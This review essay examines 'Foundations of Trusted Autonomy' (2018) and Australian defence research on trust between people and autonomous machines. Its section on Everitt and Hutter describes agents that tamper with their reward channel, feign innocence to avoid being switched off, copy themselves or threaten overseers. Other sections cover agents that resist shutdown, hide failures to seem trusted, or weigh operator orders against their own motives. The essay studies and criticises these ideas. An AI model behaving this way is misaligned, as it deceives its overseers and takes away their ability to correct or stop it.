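# "Foundations of Trusted Autonomy" (2018) and trusted autonomy research in Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group

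## How the book came about and what it means by trusted autonomy

Trusted autonomy is a field of research on machines that act on their own, and on when people and such machines can rely on each other. *Trusted Autonomy* (Wheeler, 2015), a technical report for Australia's Department of Defence, described the term as recently coined. *Foundations of Trusted Autonomy* (Abbass, Scholz and Reid, 2018) collected 21 chapters on the subject by computer scientists, psychologists, philosophers and defence staff, and Springer made the book free to read.

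Hussein Abbass is a professor at UNSW Canberra, the University of New South Wales campus at the Australian Defence Force Academy. Jason Scholz and Darryn Reid worked at the Defence Science and Technology Group (DSTG), the Department of Defence's research organisation, which has also been called DSTO and DST Group. In 2016 Scholz led its research on military decision-making and trusted autonomous systems. Reid, a theoretical computer scientist, had worked there since 1995, according to the biographies in DST Group's *Invitational Symposium on Trusted Autonomous Systems* (2016).

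DSTG paid to make the book open access. Alex Zelinsky, a roboticist and then Australia's Chief Defence Scientist, explains in a foreword dated April 2017 that Defence did this because it wanted to bring its science in this area up to a world-class standard. He also looks forward to a new research centre, which became Trusted Autonomous Systems (TAS). By 2021 its chief executive was Scholz, according to Laird's *The Eco-System for Next Generation Autonomous Systems and Shaping a Way Ahead* (2021). Zelinsky describes the book as an open enquiry "rather than assuming a stance of advocacy". The contents mostly support that description, though a sponsor that wants the technology has an obvious interest in giving it. One chapter offers a proof that, under stated assumptions, creative autonomous machines tend to be untrustworthy.

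Zelinsky dates the start of the work to a "first invitational symposium" in July 2015. He does not name it, but it was most likely the Emerging Disruptive Technologies Assessment Symposium, which DSTG and UNSW co-hosted that month (DST Group, *Students present innovative ideas in Trusted Autonomy*, 2015). Abbass spoke there on trust, and Scholz on "machine plasticity", an idea of Reid's discussed below. The same month, DSTG began Program Tyche, a research initiative under Scholz. According to Hanlon's *Partnering with Joint and Operations Analysis Division*, its goal was to rank among the world's top five in the field within seven years. A second symposium followed on 9–11 May 2016 under the motto "Surviving the Unpredicted". Its speakers included Marcus Hutter, David Aha and Adrian Pearce, who all co-wrote chapters of the book. Reid gave a keynote that is in effect a first draft of his closing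 chapter.

The book has three parts. The first covers the artificial intelligence an autonomous machine would need, from a mathematical theory of ideal agents to swarms and games. The second is about trust. The third is about how the two relate, and whether a machine with its own motives can still be worth relying on. The book also includes short pieces by practitioners, several from the Department of Defence, among the longer academic chapters.

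### What the editors mean by autonomy

Abbass and colleagues define an agent as anything that acts in an environment, and they require an autonomous agent to persist. They would not call an agent autonomous if its first action destroyed it. To analyse action, they use the "action trinity" of intent, capability and awareness, which Scholz and D. A. Lambert published in 2007. Intent is the state of affairs the agent wants, and awareness is its understanding of the current state. Capability is anything that changes that understanding, usually by changing the world. The agent chooses a capability based on the difference between awareness and intent.

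A driverless vehicle, for example, has to bring water to an outpost by noon. At ten o'clock it is 20 km away, and at 20 km/h the main road would get it there by eleven. Then its camera shows that the bridge just ahead has gone. Driving on would no longer shrink the gap, so the vehicle looks for an action that would and finds a 35 km detour, which takes an hour and three-quarters and still meets the deadline. If the detour floods, the vehicle cannot close the gap, and the intent has to change to a later arrival or a return to base. The editors summarise this by saying that an agent "seeks achievable intent".

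This describes feedback control, and a thermostat, with its set temperature, reading and heater, fits most of it. The trinity therefore cannot by itself separate autonomy from automation. That distinction depends on the persistence requirement and on the editors' later remark that fairly simple automation is enough where nothing is uncertain. The definition of capability also allows a vehicle to close the gap by tampering with its own position sensor, which would change its awareness without moving the vehicle.

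The editors borrow from a self-help book, Stephen Covey's *The Seven Habits of Highly Effective People*, to describe the social side of autonomy. Covey describes people as maturing from dependence through independence to interdependence, and the editors propose the same path for machines. A dependent supply vehicle stops when its radio link drops, while an independent one carries on alone. An interdependent one shares maps and loads with other vehicles and with people, but can operate independently if jamming cuts it off. The editors also warn against co-dependence, as when two vehicles navigate by a single map stored in one of them and an enemy hits that one. The psychology is thin and nobody tested the idea on machines, but it is a sensible design rule for forces that expect jamming. It also fits a recommendation the editors quote from the US Defense Science Board, which in 2012 urged the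 Pentagon to stop grading "levels of autonomy" and to think about collaboration between people and systems.

### Trust in both directions

If mature autonomy is interdependence, both the human and the machine must be able to trust. In the full form of trusted autonomy, both parties are autonomous, and each has to establish trust in itself and then in the other, so the machine must also judge the person. The editors observe that most research starts with trust between people and then asks which parts of it apply to a person using a machine. They accept this approach where the aim is only to get people to accept the machine. In the middle part of the book, they moved a chapter on human-robot interaction ahead of the general discussions of trust so that trust between people would not be the starting point.

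Definitions of trusted autonomy differed within DSTG. Wheeler, from the same division as Scholz and Reid, defined it as a research field that aims to minimise operator intervention and oversight. Trustworthiness was how well a system does its task without an operator stepping in, and trust was the operator's perception of that. This definition covered only a person's trust in a machine. A few months later, Abbass, Petraki and colleagues (2015), in *Trusted Autonomy and Cognitive Cyber Symbiosis*, defined the field as the design of the interaction between two entities, human or machine, each with some autonomy. Abbass and Petraki also argued that trust requires autonomy, since an agent that cannot choose to act otherwise cannot trust anyone. The book follows this second approach.

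Suppose the supply vehicle's operator radios that the ford is shallow while the vehicle's own sensor suggests deep water. A machine that obeys every report can be endangered by a single bad one, so the vehicle could keep a record of how often this operator has been right, discount reports sent late in a long shift, and weigh this one accordingly. An engineer could build that today, but it is less clear whether it amounts to trusting the operator. If trust is a willingness to be vulnerable, the truster needs something to lose. This may be why the persistence requirement matters, since a machine built to keep going does stand to lose something by driving into a river on bad advice. The editors leave the question open and say only that the answer must come from studying the machine's own nature.

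### Reid's test for autonomy

In *Towards Machine Plasticity*, a talk of July 2015, Scholz quoted Reid as saying that the number of militarily usable systems one could truly regard as autonomous was "precisely zero". Scholz gave examples of what he took to be mere automation. Rain had stopped a Hyundai competition for driverless cars. Robot vacuum cleaners had sold more than 14 million units but needed their owners to prepare the floor. Of 24 entrants in a robotics challenge run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, one could get up after falling. These examples are more than a decade old and are a poor guide to machines now. The underlying complaint is that such machines work because somebody has made their surroundings predictable, which an enemy will not do.

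Reid's closing chapter, *An Autonomy Interrogative*, approaches autonomy through economics. Deciding means committing scarce resources to one option rather than another, so an autonomous agent is an economic agent. He thinks the hard cases are those where the agent is itself the resource it must allocate, as when a vehicle picks a road, and where no calculation can remove the uncertainty.

He distinguishes such uncertainty from ordinary risk, where the outcome is unknown but the chances can be measured, as when one tyre in fifty fails on a given surface. Epistemic uncertainty, which he takes from the economist Frank Knight, arises when there is too little experience to know the chances. If only two convoys have ever used the road, nobody knows how often it is mined, though enough convoys would reveal this. Ontological uncertainty, which he credits to John Maynard Keynes, is worse because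 nobody can list the possible outcomes in advance, even in principle. For example, an enemy who studies how the vehicle plans and changes tactics in response keeps making new outcomes possible.

That distinction is why Reid objects to Bayesian methods, in which an agent assigns probabilities to all the relevant states of the world and revises them as evidence comes in. He questions where the initial list of states comes from, because an agent with an incomplete list can revise its probabilities correctly and still be caught out. Keynes had written that investors cope by assuming present conditions will last, following the majority, deferring to experts and ignoring what they do not know. Small errors then accumulate unnoticed until a crash, which is how Reid interprets the financial crisis of 2007–2008. He expects machines built on the same assumptions to fail in the same way, suddenly and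 after a long run of apparent success.

### From incompleteness to the battlefield

Reid looks to mathematical logic for a deeper foundation than the record of financial crashes. Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent system of axioms with mechanically checkable rules and enough arithmetic contains statements it can neither prove nor refute. Alan Turing proved that no single procedure can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will ever stop. Both proofs rely on self-reference. Reid argues that prediction inside a market or a war is also self-referential, because the forecast changes what people do and so changes the thing forecast. On this argument, questions about the future are in general "paradoxical" and cannot be answered from inside the system.

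He adds an argument from data compression. Predicting a sequence means having a rule shorter than the sequence, and there are too few short rules to cover most sequences. Fewer than one in a thousand strings of *n* binary digits can come from a program more than ten digits shorter than the string. Most conceivable histories therefore follow no short rule.

I think less of this reaches the battlefield than Reid claims. He gives no worked military case, and I would need one to be convinced otherwise.

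Turing's theorem shows that no single method can determine, for every program, whether it will stop. Each program still either stops or does not, and people can often work out which. Self-reference need not produce paradox either. Suppose a planner announces that *x* per cent of traffic will take a bridge, and some drivers respond by avoiding it, so that 80 − 0.6*x* per cent take it. An announcement of 50 per cent then comes true. The problem is harder if an ambusher always waits on the road the planner names as safe, because any such forecast makes itself false. But if the planner chooses between two roads by tossing a coin, the ambusher has only an even chance of picking the right one, which is ordinary risk. The compression argument has a similar gap, because real environments are not strings drawn at random from all possible strings.

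Reid's practical premise can do without the theorems. Designers do leave things off their lists, and opponents do look for what is missing.

### Could anyone measure plasticity?

Reid says autonomous machines need plasticity, by which he means the ability to cope, in a social setting and within acceptable limits, with future states of the environment that nobody predicted or could have predicted. He considers a machine without plasticity an automation, however clever its algorithms. He had already treated autonomy as a matter of degree in his May 2016 keynote, *Unpredictable Outcomes in Unstructured Environments*, where he described a machine as autonomous "only to the extent that it manifests plasticity". In his speaker notes, he adds that this convention serves more to rule out what is not autonomous than to define what is.

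The chapter sketches a measure that draws on ergodic theory, the mathematics of long-run averages. In an ergodic system, the average over a long enough history matches the average over all possible states, so more data brings more knowledge. Reid holds that wars and markets do not behave this way, and he ranks their unpredictability on a scale with K-systems and Bernoulli systems near the top. Even a random sequence contains stretches that look regular, and their length is roughly the logarithm of the length of the whole sequence. A million coin tosses, for example, will typically include about twenty identical results in a row. Reid argues that a machine that survives in a K-system for longer than such a stretch must be doing more than exploiting a lucky period of regularity.

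The ergodic hierarchy is the wrong basis for Reid's test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ergodic Hierarchy* (2011) sets out the standard classification, in which every Bernoulli system is a K-system and every system in the hierarchy is ergodic. Reid puts Bernoulli systems and K-systems outside the ergodic class, and in a footnote he reverses the relation between them. Yet repeated tosses of a fair coin form a Bernoulli system. The next toss is unpredictable, but the share of heads settles at a half, and anyone who keeps tossing will learn it. A machine could therefore pass Reid's test by handling measurable chance, the mildest of his kinds of uncertainty. His worry about environments whose rules change still stands, but those environments fall outside the hierarchy.

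Reid admits in another footnote that he has found it hard to define what counts as surviving. If it only means not being destroyed, a vehicle that stays parked in a bunker would qualify.

Reid's 2016 notes contain a more promising idea. He writes that handling unpredictable events in general is an uncomputable ideal, but that handling *unpredicted* ones is computable and will suffice in practice. This suggests a test in which one team builds the vehicle, another devises disturbances the builders have not seen, and the score is how often the vehicle still completes its task or gets home. Each disturbance works only once, since afterwards the builders know about it, and the score holds only for the kinds of surprise the second team thought of. Reid's DSTG colleague Pincombe (2016) made the same concession at the symposium, in *Scenarios for Autonomy*: "Plasticity only exists within bounds".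 Plasticity therefore looks measurable, but only as a score against a stated range of surprises.

### Barbells and self-knowledge

Reid borrows a way to act under such uncertainty from bond traders. Their barbell strategy puts most of one's resources somewhere very safe, a little into long shots, and nothing in between. An agent that has 100 units and cannot function below 80 might keep 90 at a safe return of 1 per cent and spread the other 10 over one-unit bets that each pay 30 units or nothing. It ends with 90.9 if every bet fails and 120.9 if one succeeds. A rival that puts all 100 into a middling asset returning 6 per cent ends most years with 106, which is more than the barbell agent has when its bets fail. But in a crash that its model left out, the rival loses 60 per cent and can no longer function. The barbell agent stays above 80 without having to estimate the chance of such a crash.

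Reid thinks armies already work like this when they hold a third of their force in reserve without knowing what they will use it for. In the keynote he also concluded that a machine too expensive to lose is much less useful to a commander, because machines are useful when losing them is more acceptable than losing soldiers. He said such an agent should assume that its safeguards hold and that its bets will fail, and should look for evidence against both assumptions.

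The strategy also has weaknesses. If the agent keeps betting the same proportions and goes three rounds without a win, it is left with about 75, which is below its floor, so it has to shrink its bets as it loses. A more serious problem is that the strategy depends on having a safe option. Investors have government bonds, but a vehicle in contested country has nothing comparable, and the belief that a reserve position is secure is itself a forecast. Under ontological uncertainty, the barbell reduces the agent's dependence on prediction but does not eliminate it.

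How much an agent should keep safe depends on how much loss it can bear, so Reid concludes that autonomous machines need a theory of self. The supply vehicle may not know how likely a flood is, but if it knows that it stalls in 80 cm of water, it can measure the ford before crossing. Reid presents this as replacing an impossible problem, predicting the world, with a smaller one. He concedes that self-knowledge also has limits, since an agent observes itself from the inside, and he proposes setting the boundaries cautiously. The chapter reports no machine that does any of this, and a vehicle that knows its wading depth may still not know that its seals have deteriorated.

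Reid says that where the boundaries should lie also depends on how well the wider group can absorb a failure. A vehicle with another an hour behind it can take a risk at the ford that a lone vehicle cannot, provided it has good evidence that the other will come.

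## When a machine's goals and motives make it hard to trust

Reid worries about machines that cannot foresee what will happen to them. A machine that learned and planned almost perfectly would avoid much of this problem, but people might still be unable to trust it because of its goals. In *Universal Artificial Intelligence*, an early chapter of the book, Everitt and Hutter mathematically examine such a machine, which Hutter calls AIXI.

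After each action, AIXI receives a percept, made up of an observation (such as a camera image) and a reward between 0 and 1. To predict what its next action will bring, it considers every computer program that would have produced its percepts so far. It gives each program a weight of 2^(−*L*), where *L* is the program's length in binary digits, so a program ten digits longer than another counts about a thousandth as much. It chooses the course of action with the highest expected total reward, discounting later rewards so that the total stays finite. If some program could simulate the environment, AIXI's predictions converge on the true probabilities.

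Reid asked where a Bayesian agent's list of possible states comes from. AIXI's list contains everything computable, so no computer can run AIXI itself. Researchers have built simplified versions, one of which learned several Atari games from the screen. The guarantee also covers only the actions the agent takes, so a vehicle that never tries the northern road may never learn what that road is like.

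In *Unifying Foundations of Intelligent Agents*, a talk at DSTG's symposium, Hutter (2016) said the theory reduces all the conceptual problems of AI to computational ones. The safety half of the chapter suggests that some conceptual problems remain, since more computing power does not help an agent whose goal is badly chosen.

### Changing the goal or faking the reward

An optimiser pursues its goal as written, even if the designer meant something else. Everitt and Hutter cite an experiment in which an evolutionary algorithm designed a radio circuit. The winning design had no oscillator, which such circuits normally need. It used radio waves from a nearby computer instead, so it would have failed anywhere else.

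An agent that can rewrite its own code might also swap its goal for an easier one. The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro had argued that intelligent systems would avoid this, since changing their goal would make them less likely to achieve their present one. Everitt and Hutter report that it depends on how the agent is built. Some designs produce agents that protect their goals, while others produce agents that are indifferent to changes or actively seek them. Suppose a supply vehicle could replace the goal "deliver water" with "stay parked". It would rate the change very poorly if it used its present goal, because no water would arrive, but would give it a perfect score if it used the new one.

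Everitt and Hutter consider counterfeit reward the harder problem. Reward reaches the agent through some channel, perhaps a network cable from its designers, and an agent that maximises reward has a strong incentive to take over that channel. Omohundro's argument doesn't rule this out, because the agent keeps its goal and achieves it very efficiently. The vehicle that tampers with its own position sensor exploits a similar loophole in the editors' action trinity.

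The agent's incentive to tamper depends on how far ahead it looks. Suppose honest work earns a reward of 0.6 per step, while tampering earns nothing for five steps and 1 per step after that. If each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by 0.9, honest work is worth 6 in total and tampering about 5.9. If the multiplier is 0.99, honest work is worth 60 and tampering about 95. A short-sighted agent is therefore safer in this example, but less useful for tasks that require patience.

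Securing the channel helps, but Everitt and Hutter call this a brittle kind of safety because it pits the agent's intelligence against its designers' precautions. An agent that had seized its reward might behave innocently to avoid being switched off, copy itself elsewhere, or threaten the people who could stop it. They discuss three other designs:

- **Knowledge-seeking agents** value only learning about the world. They do not counterfeit their percepts, since there is little to learn from a signal one has written oneself. But it is hard to get them to do anything other than science.
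- **Utility agents** value states of the world instead of a reward signal, and well-designed ones also avoid the problem. Somebody must then write down exactly which states are good, which Everitt and Hutter think next to impossible. The agent also loses much of the benefit of learning what people want as it goes along.
- **Value-learning agents** work out what people want from evidence such as their behaviour. Critics object that such an agent could tamper with the evidence. A vehicle that learns its duties from its operator's messages might do well by arranging to receive undemanding ones.

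Value learning looks the most useful of these for a machine that has to work with people, but the machine could instead tamper with the evidence it learns values from. Everitt and Hutter mention proposed fixes but do not claim that any of them solves the problem.

### Why a constant added to the reward can matter

The same mathematics defines an agent's death as receiving no more percepts. Some of the programs AIXI considers stop producing output, so its predicted probabilities can add up to less than 1. If only two percepts are possible and each has a probability of 0.4, the missing 0.2 is the agent's estimate of its chance of dying.

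Shifting all of an agent's rewards by a constant normally doesn't change its choices, but it can turn a self-preserving agent into a suicidal one if the reward for being dead stays at 0. When the rewards for staying alive lie between 0 and 1, death is the worst outcome. Suppose surviving the next step would bring a reward of 0.5. An action with a 0.2 chance of death is then worth 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so the agent prefers a safe action worth 0.5. If 1 is subtracted from every reward for staying alive, those rewards lie between −1 and 0, and death becomes the best outcome. The risky action is now worth −0.4 and the safe one −0.5, so the agent takes the risk.

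A capable self-preserving agent may be very hard to stop, while a suicidal one has no reason to limit the damage it does as it destroys itself. The editors argue that an autonomous agent must persist, but if designers meet that requirement by making the machine value its own survival, they also give it a reason to resist being switched off.

### Machines that choose new goals

Everitt and Hutter treat a change of goal mainly as a fault, but Johnson, Floyd and colleagues (2018), in *Goal Reasoning and Trusted Autonomy*, want machines to change goals deliberately. Several of them worked at the US Naval Research Laboratory, which has an obvious use for underwater vehicles that can operate for long periods without orders. Aha (2018), one of the co-authors, distinguishes changing a plan from changing an objective in the overview *Goal Reasoning*. For example, the United States had a stated objective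 of peace with the Axis powers before the attack on Pearl Harbor and abandoned it soon afterwards.

In the simplest model, the planner produces a plan and a list of what the agent should observe while carrying it out. The agent compares this list with what it actually observes. If they differ, it generates possible explanations, proposes goals to suit them, and decides which goals to pursue. For example, a supply vehicle that expects a staffed checkpoint and finds it empty might explain this as a routine move or an attack. It could then carry on, report the empty post or turn back.

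The loop can respond only to discrepancies that reach it. In one test on an underwater vehicle, the low-level software lost track of the vehicle's motion. The vehicle strayed far off course, and the software never reported this to the goal-reasoning agent.

One version of the agent, M-ARTUE, chooses among goals using three built-in motives: to do what operators ask, to conserve resources and options, and to explore. For each goal, it multiplies each motive's urgency by how well the goal serves that motive, then adds the results. For example, ignoring exploration, obeying an order might score 1 for the operator motive and 0.1 for conservation, while recharging scores 0 and 0.8. If the operator motive has an urgency of 0.2 and conservation 0.9, the order totals 0.29 and recharging 0.72, so the machine recharges. The operator motive becomes more urgent the longer orders go unmet, and once its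 urgency reaches 0.7, the order totals 0.79 and the machine obeys. An operator who wants immediate obedience may not like a machine that weighs orders against its other motives.

In a simulated Mars rover task at three levels of difficulty, M-ARTUE performed about as well as an earlier agent whose goal-choosing rules people had written by hand, but required less engineering effort.

Johnson and colleagues offer two safeguards. The first is to show the operator the agent's goal, reasons and expectations. The second is to generate each vehicle's controller automatically from a logical specification, so that it provably follows certain rules, such as returning to base when fuel is low. The vehicle is guaranteed to behave as specified only if the environment behaves as assumed, and Reid is concerned about the case where it doesn't.

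They also describe an agent that estimates how far its operator trusts it, which they call inverse trust. The agent cannot see the operator's opinion, so it infers from its own performance whether trust is rising or falling. When it judges its behaviour untrustworthy, it tries a different behaviour. This worked in preliminary, limited simulations with agents whose goals were fixed. Johnson and colleagues suggest making trust a further motive in M-ARTUE, but that would bring back the problem of counterfeit reward, because an agent that scores itself on being trusted can gain by hiding its failures. Basing the estimate on task performance makes this harder, provided the agent does not also control how its performance is measured.

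### When a machine refuses an order

"Rebel agents" go further and object to a goal or reject it. A rebel agent may do this because it has information its operator lacks, because the order would break a built-in moral rule, or because it judges itself unsuited to the task. For example, the supply vehicle has a good reason to refuse to cross a ford if its sensor shows deep water while its operator insists the water is shallow.

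Johnson and colleagues point out that refusal can raise or lower trust. An expert objection made at the right moment may lead the operator to give the machine more freedom, while an unexplained one may lead the operator to stop using it. But a vehicle with a broken depth sensor would refuse in the same way as one whose refusal had saved its cargo. A fluent justification is therefore not enough, and the operator needs something to check, such as the vehicle's depth reading alongside a second vehicle's. Johnson and colleagues planned to have agents explain their refusals and negotiate over them, but had not yet done so when they wrote the chapter.

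### Swarms with different motives

*Computational Motivation, Autonomy and Trustworthiness* (Merrick, Klyne and Hardhienata, 2018) reports experiments with swarms, which are groups of simple agents that each react to their neighbours. In the classic model, every agent moves toward the average position of those nearby, matches their heading and avoids collisions. Merrick and colleagues add motives borrowed from psychology. In the simplest version, each goal has an incentive value, and an agent prefers goals whose value is close to the one it favours. Power-motivated agents favour high values, achievement-motivated agents favour middle values, and affiliation-motivated agents favour low values.

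Their *Breadcrumbs* game for Android phones shows the effect. A player drops crumbs to lure a crowd of agents into one of two rooms, and agents with similar motives gather around similar crumbs.

A second experiment used curiosity to guide the swarm. Simulated robots had to find workplace hazards using surveillance camera images, without any description of what a hazard looks like. The software grouped similar images and treated a group as less novel the more often it appeared. Moderately novel images created peaks on a map, and the robots moved toward them. The robots gathered when the experimenters added hazards and dispersed when they removed them. Because this method favours unusual images, the robots could overlook a hazard that had become familiar.

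The third compared 30 agents without motives with 30 that had them, of which 12 were motivated mainly by affiliation, 12 by achievement and 6 by power. All started from a single point, like robots unloaded from a truck, and searched an artificial landscape built from nine points of interest. The motivated swarm found significantly more goals, and its agents settled on more of them. The power-motivated agents tended to look for new tasks, while the affiliation-motivated ones searched locally. Motives also helped when agents could communicate only over short distances, because each could carry on without the others.

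The group performs better because its members behave differently, but two robots in the same situation may do different things, and an operator who does not know their motives may see only inconsistency. A swarm that sets its own goals can also change them during a mission. Testing every branch of the code beforehand would not show what the swarm will do, because that depends on what it experiences.

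None of these experiments measured trust, and Merrick and colleagues knew of little or no work combining models of motivation and trust. *Towards understanding the impact of swarm motion on human trust* offers some indirect evidence from 20 trials in which novices used a robot swarm as an automated cloakroom, with the robots moving either in a grid or more organically. The style of motion affected how predictable the swarm seemed, but the researchers concluded that performance and reliability mattered more for trust. Because they controlled performance across the two conditions, the study is better evidence that motion mattered little than that performance mattered a lot. It gives some reason to think that people will accept robots that move less regularly if the swarm does its job.

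### A theorem against creative machines

In their chapter *Are Autonomous-and-Creative Machines Intrinsically Untrustworthy?*, Bringsjord and Govindarajulu (2018) answer with a qualified yes. The idea first seemed plausible to them for machines, on formal grounds. They then asked whether it also held for people, and found support in psychology. Dan Ariely argues in his book on dishonesty that people lie routinely because they are good at inventing stories that excuse it.

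In the theorem, one agent asks another to perform an action toward some goal, and the second agent agrees. An ideal observer, who knows what both agents believe and want and draws every conclusion that follows, must decide whether the second agent is trustworthy. The result depends heavily on the definitions.

- **Creativity** means acting in ways that surprise others, given what they believe and expect.
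- **Autonomy** means doing whatever brings the agent the most utility, where working out which action that is belongs to a class of problems that no computer can solve in general. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu assume that only an "oracle", an imaginary device that answers such questions, can settle it.
- **Trust** requires believing that the other party wants the goal and wants to perform the action in its service. If that belief is missing, the other party counts as untrustworthy for that task.

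In the proof, the second agent is creative, so it may want to surprise the first by not doing what it agreed to do. It is also autonomous, so the observer cannot work out whether it will. Under a further principle, an observer should find an agent untrustworthy if the required desires are as likely to be absent as present and the observer has no other rational basis for trust. The observer therefore finds the second agent untrustworthy.

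The proof depends mostly on that last principle but does not establish that its conditions hold. Being unable to calculate what an agent will do does not make betrayal and cooperation equally likely. If a vehicle has delivered its cargo on 990 of 1,000 trips, an observer has a rational basis for trusting it on the next, even if the observer cannot calculate its decision. The proof works only if there is no such record, but the theorem's statement does not exclude one. The proof also has the gap that weakened Reid's use of Turing, because a class of problems can be unsolvable in general even when the case at hand is easy.

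Bringsjord and Govindarajulu ran three small simulations with ShadowProver, an automated theorem prover they use to reason about beliefs and desires. One agent wants block 3 on block 1, but block 2 is in the way, so it asks another agent to remove block 2.

In the first simulation, the helper is not autonomous. It acts when its controller asks, provided it believes that the controller wants the goal and that the action is necessary. The observer can prove that the helper will act, so it trusts the helper. The second simulation removes the information that the helper believes the action is necessary. The observer can no longer prove that the helper will act, so it does not trust it. In the third, which is closest to the theorem, the observer cannot prove for any action both that the helper will perform it and that the first agent believes so, and it again withholds trust. ShadowProver handled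 all three simulations in about 30 seconds on a 2011 laptop.

The second simulation is more revealing because a missing premise is enough to remove trust, without any appeal to creativity or an oracle. The simulations show what follows from trusting only what one can prove, a rule under which few people would trust a colleague.

Bringsjord and Govindarajulu themselves call the theorem naïve and describe their definition of autonomy as a "trick" that stands in for a full account. They expect some readers to find the construction ad hoc, and accept that the proof might fail for other kinds of creativity. They invite readers to test the idea in other frameworks, including AIXI. They still believe the theorem reflects a real connection, and want engineers to build in binding rules against violating people's desires in specified circumstances.

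### The reply that real autonomy is ethical

Hooker and Kim (2019), in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion, that an autonomous action cannot be unethical. Their argument works as a reply to the theorem, though they did not write it as one. They complain that AI researchers confuse autonomy with independence. In the Kantian tradition, an autonomous action is one that the agent's own reasons can explain. Reasons can explain an action only if they are coherent, and they are coherent only if they satisfy ethical principles.

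Under this test, a reason that justifies an action for one agent must justify it for every agent with the same reason. The test is meant to rule out lying for convenience, because if everyone lied whenever it was convenient, nobody would believe the lies and lying would stop being convenient. Lying to the Nazi police about where Anne Frank was hiding passes, because it would still keep her location from them even if everyone in that position lied.

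Hooker and Kim derive a duty to respect other agents' autonomy in a similar way. A robot may grab a thief's arm, since unethical behaviour is not an exercise of autonomy, but it must not lock its owner in a closet to prevent tax fraud, because that would also stop the owner from doing many ethical things.

The two sides use "autonomy" for different properties. For Bringsjord and Govindarajulu, no computer can work out an autonomous agent's choice. In an earlier version of the Kantian argument, Hooker (2018) allows a machine to be autonomous even if its owner can deduce everything it will do from its program. Hooker's example is a household robot that leaves the dishes unwashed because its joints are rusting and its mechanic has told it to avoid water. This robot could be a clear case of autonomy for Hooker and have none by the theorem's definition. Both results can hold, but neither is much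 of a guide to a machine that fits only the other side's definition.

The Kantian argument also has a weak step, because Hooker and Kim need "explain" to mean something closer to "justify". A thief's wish for money explains a theft, though it would not justify everyone in stealing. Likewise, "it maximises reward" fully explains why an agent would seize its reward channel. A machine that fails their test would not count as autonomous, but it would be just as dangerous.

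Hooker and Kim's practical advice still holds despite this objection. They imagine a self-driving ambulance with instructions to use its siren for non-emergency trips between particular places at particular times. Each instruction looks harmless because it applies so rarely. But the real reason for all of them is to save time, and if every ambulance acted on that reason, drivers would learn to ignore sirens. A designer therefore has to find the real reason for a machine's behaviour before judging it. Hooker and Kim admit that this could be difficult with neural networks, whose outputs they regard as causes of behaviour, not reasons for it. They would require an autonomous machine to give its reasons, but Ariely's storytellers can also give reasons, and often these aren't the ones they acted on.

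## How people judge machines, and how a classifier's errors can be steered

*The Role of Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Lewis, Sycara and Walker, 2018) reviews research on how people decide how far to rely on a machine. People overuse automation when they stop checking it or follow its bad advice, and they underuse it when they ignore a system that would have helped. In most of the studies, a robot's reliability affects trust a good deal, while explanations of what it is doing matter less.

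People can also act in ways that don't match what they say about a machine. In one experiment, a robot led participants to a room by a needlessly roundabout route, and the researchers then staged a fire emergency. Participants generally followed the robot out, including some who had rated it a bad guide. In an earlier computer simulation by the same team, people who thought less of the robot were less likely to follow it. The people in the real building may have acted differently because they had little time to think.

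Most researchers measure trust with short questionnaires written for a single experiment, and they almost never define trust for participants. Even a carefully developed scale can measure trust poorly. In one study, scores on a 12-item scale did not change when the experimenters changed the machine's reliability, although scores on other scales did. Lewis and colleagues therefore asked researchers to agree on a set of task categories that differ in risk, uncertainty and what the person stands to lose. No such set appears to have become standard, and researchers still tend to invent their own tasks.

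### Competence and integrity

In *Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems*, Devitt (2018) asks what would make a machine worth relying on. Devitt treats trustworthiness as a disposition, like the fragility of a vase, that holds between particular parties for particular tasks. For example, a recruit who completes basic training has given a drill sergeant some evidence of being trustworthy as a soldier, but trusting the recruit with other work needs further argument.

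Devitt borrows a model from management research, *T* = *f*(*C*, *I*), in which trust depends on competence (skills, reliability and experience) and integrity (motives, honesty and character). The chapter never specifies *f*, so nobody could use the formula to calculate how much to trust a vehicle. The model is more useful for showing how trust breaks down. Between people, one dishonest act can damage trust in a way that one mistake does not, because people generalise from dishonesty to everything else someone does.

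Devitt thinks people forgive machines' mistakes less readily than people's, and gives the first death in a Tesla on Autopilot as an example. Other research partly supports this, finding that people tend to expect more of a technical aid than of a person and lose more trust in it when it fails. But Devitt's claim that a single misidentified image can end trust in an algorithm is too strong. In one study that Lewis and colleagues describe, trust in a faulty controller took six trials to reach its lowest point, then gradually recovered while the faults continued.

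Integrity is harder to apply to a machine. Devitt suggests that the integrity of the engineers and the company may be enough, provided they can explain the system honestly to experts such as regulators. That works less well for machines that choose their own goals, because the makers' good intentions no longer determine what the machine will pursue.

An anonymous reviewer objected that reliability does not belong in the model, because skills and experience produce competence while reliability is only a sign of it. Devitt replies that reliability is itself a property of a trustworthy system, and imagines a skilled, experienced carpenter who becomes unreliable after a divorce and heavy drinking. The example shows that reliability can vary while skills and experience stay the same. It does not defeat the objection, because the drinking causes the unreliable work, which is still only a sign of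 an underlying problem. Without this distinction, someone building a score could count a vehicle's delivery record twice, once as part of its competence and once as evidence for it.

### Does trust peak at the human level?

Devitt also proposes that, for a given level of integrity, trust rises with competence until a machine is about as good as a person and then falls. The main example is move 37 in the second game between AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, and the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move was very strong, but Lee could not judge it at the time because he could not tell how the program had arrived at it. Devitt then imagines such a program commanding a platoon and sending soldiers somewhere that makes no sense to them. Devitt argues that they ought not to trust the order, even if the program makes better decisions than human commanders.

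Devitt offers the curve as a hypothesis that needs testing. *Emotionless competition at work* (2025), an article from the German research institute HIIG, describes an experiment that tests part of it. The researchers asked 797 people to imagine they had just finished a poker tournament, either level with or behind a human or AI opponent. Participants trusted the AI much less when it had beaten them, and even rated it as less competent.

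That is consistent with the falling half of the curve. However, no participant faced an AI that had done worse than they had, so the experiment could not show a peak. The researchers attribute the drop to envy and threatened self-esteem, whereas Devitt attributes it to people's inability to understand the machine.

Devitt's own chapter contains a counterexample. People follow Google Maps without knowing or caring how it works, even though it plans routes faster than any person could. Perhaps trust falls mainly when a decision surprises people and they cannot check it before they have to act. A soldier, unlike a driver following a map, may not find out whether the machine was right until it is too late.

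### Stakes, institutions and the grue robot

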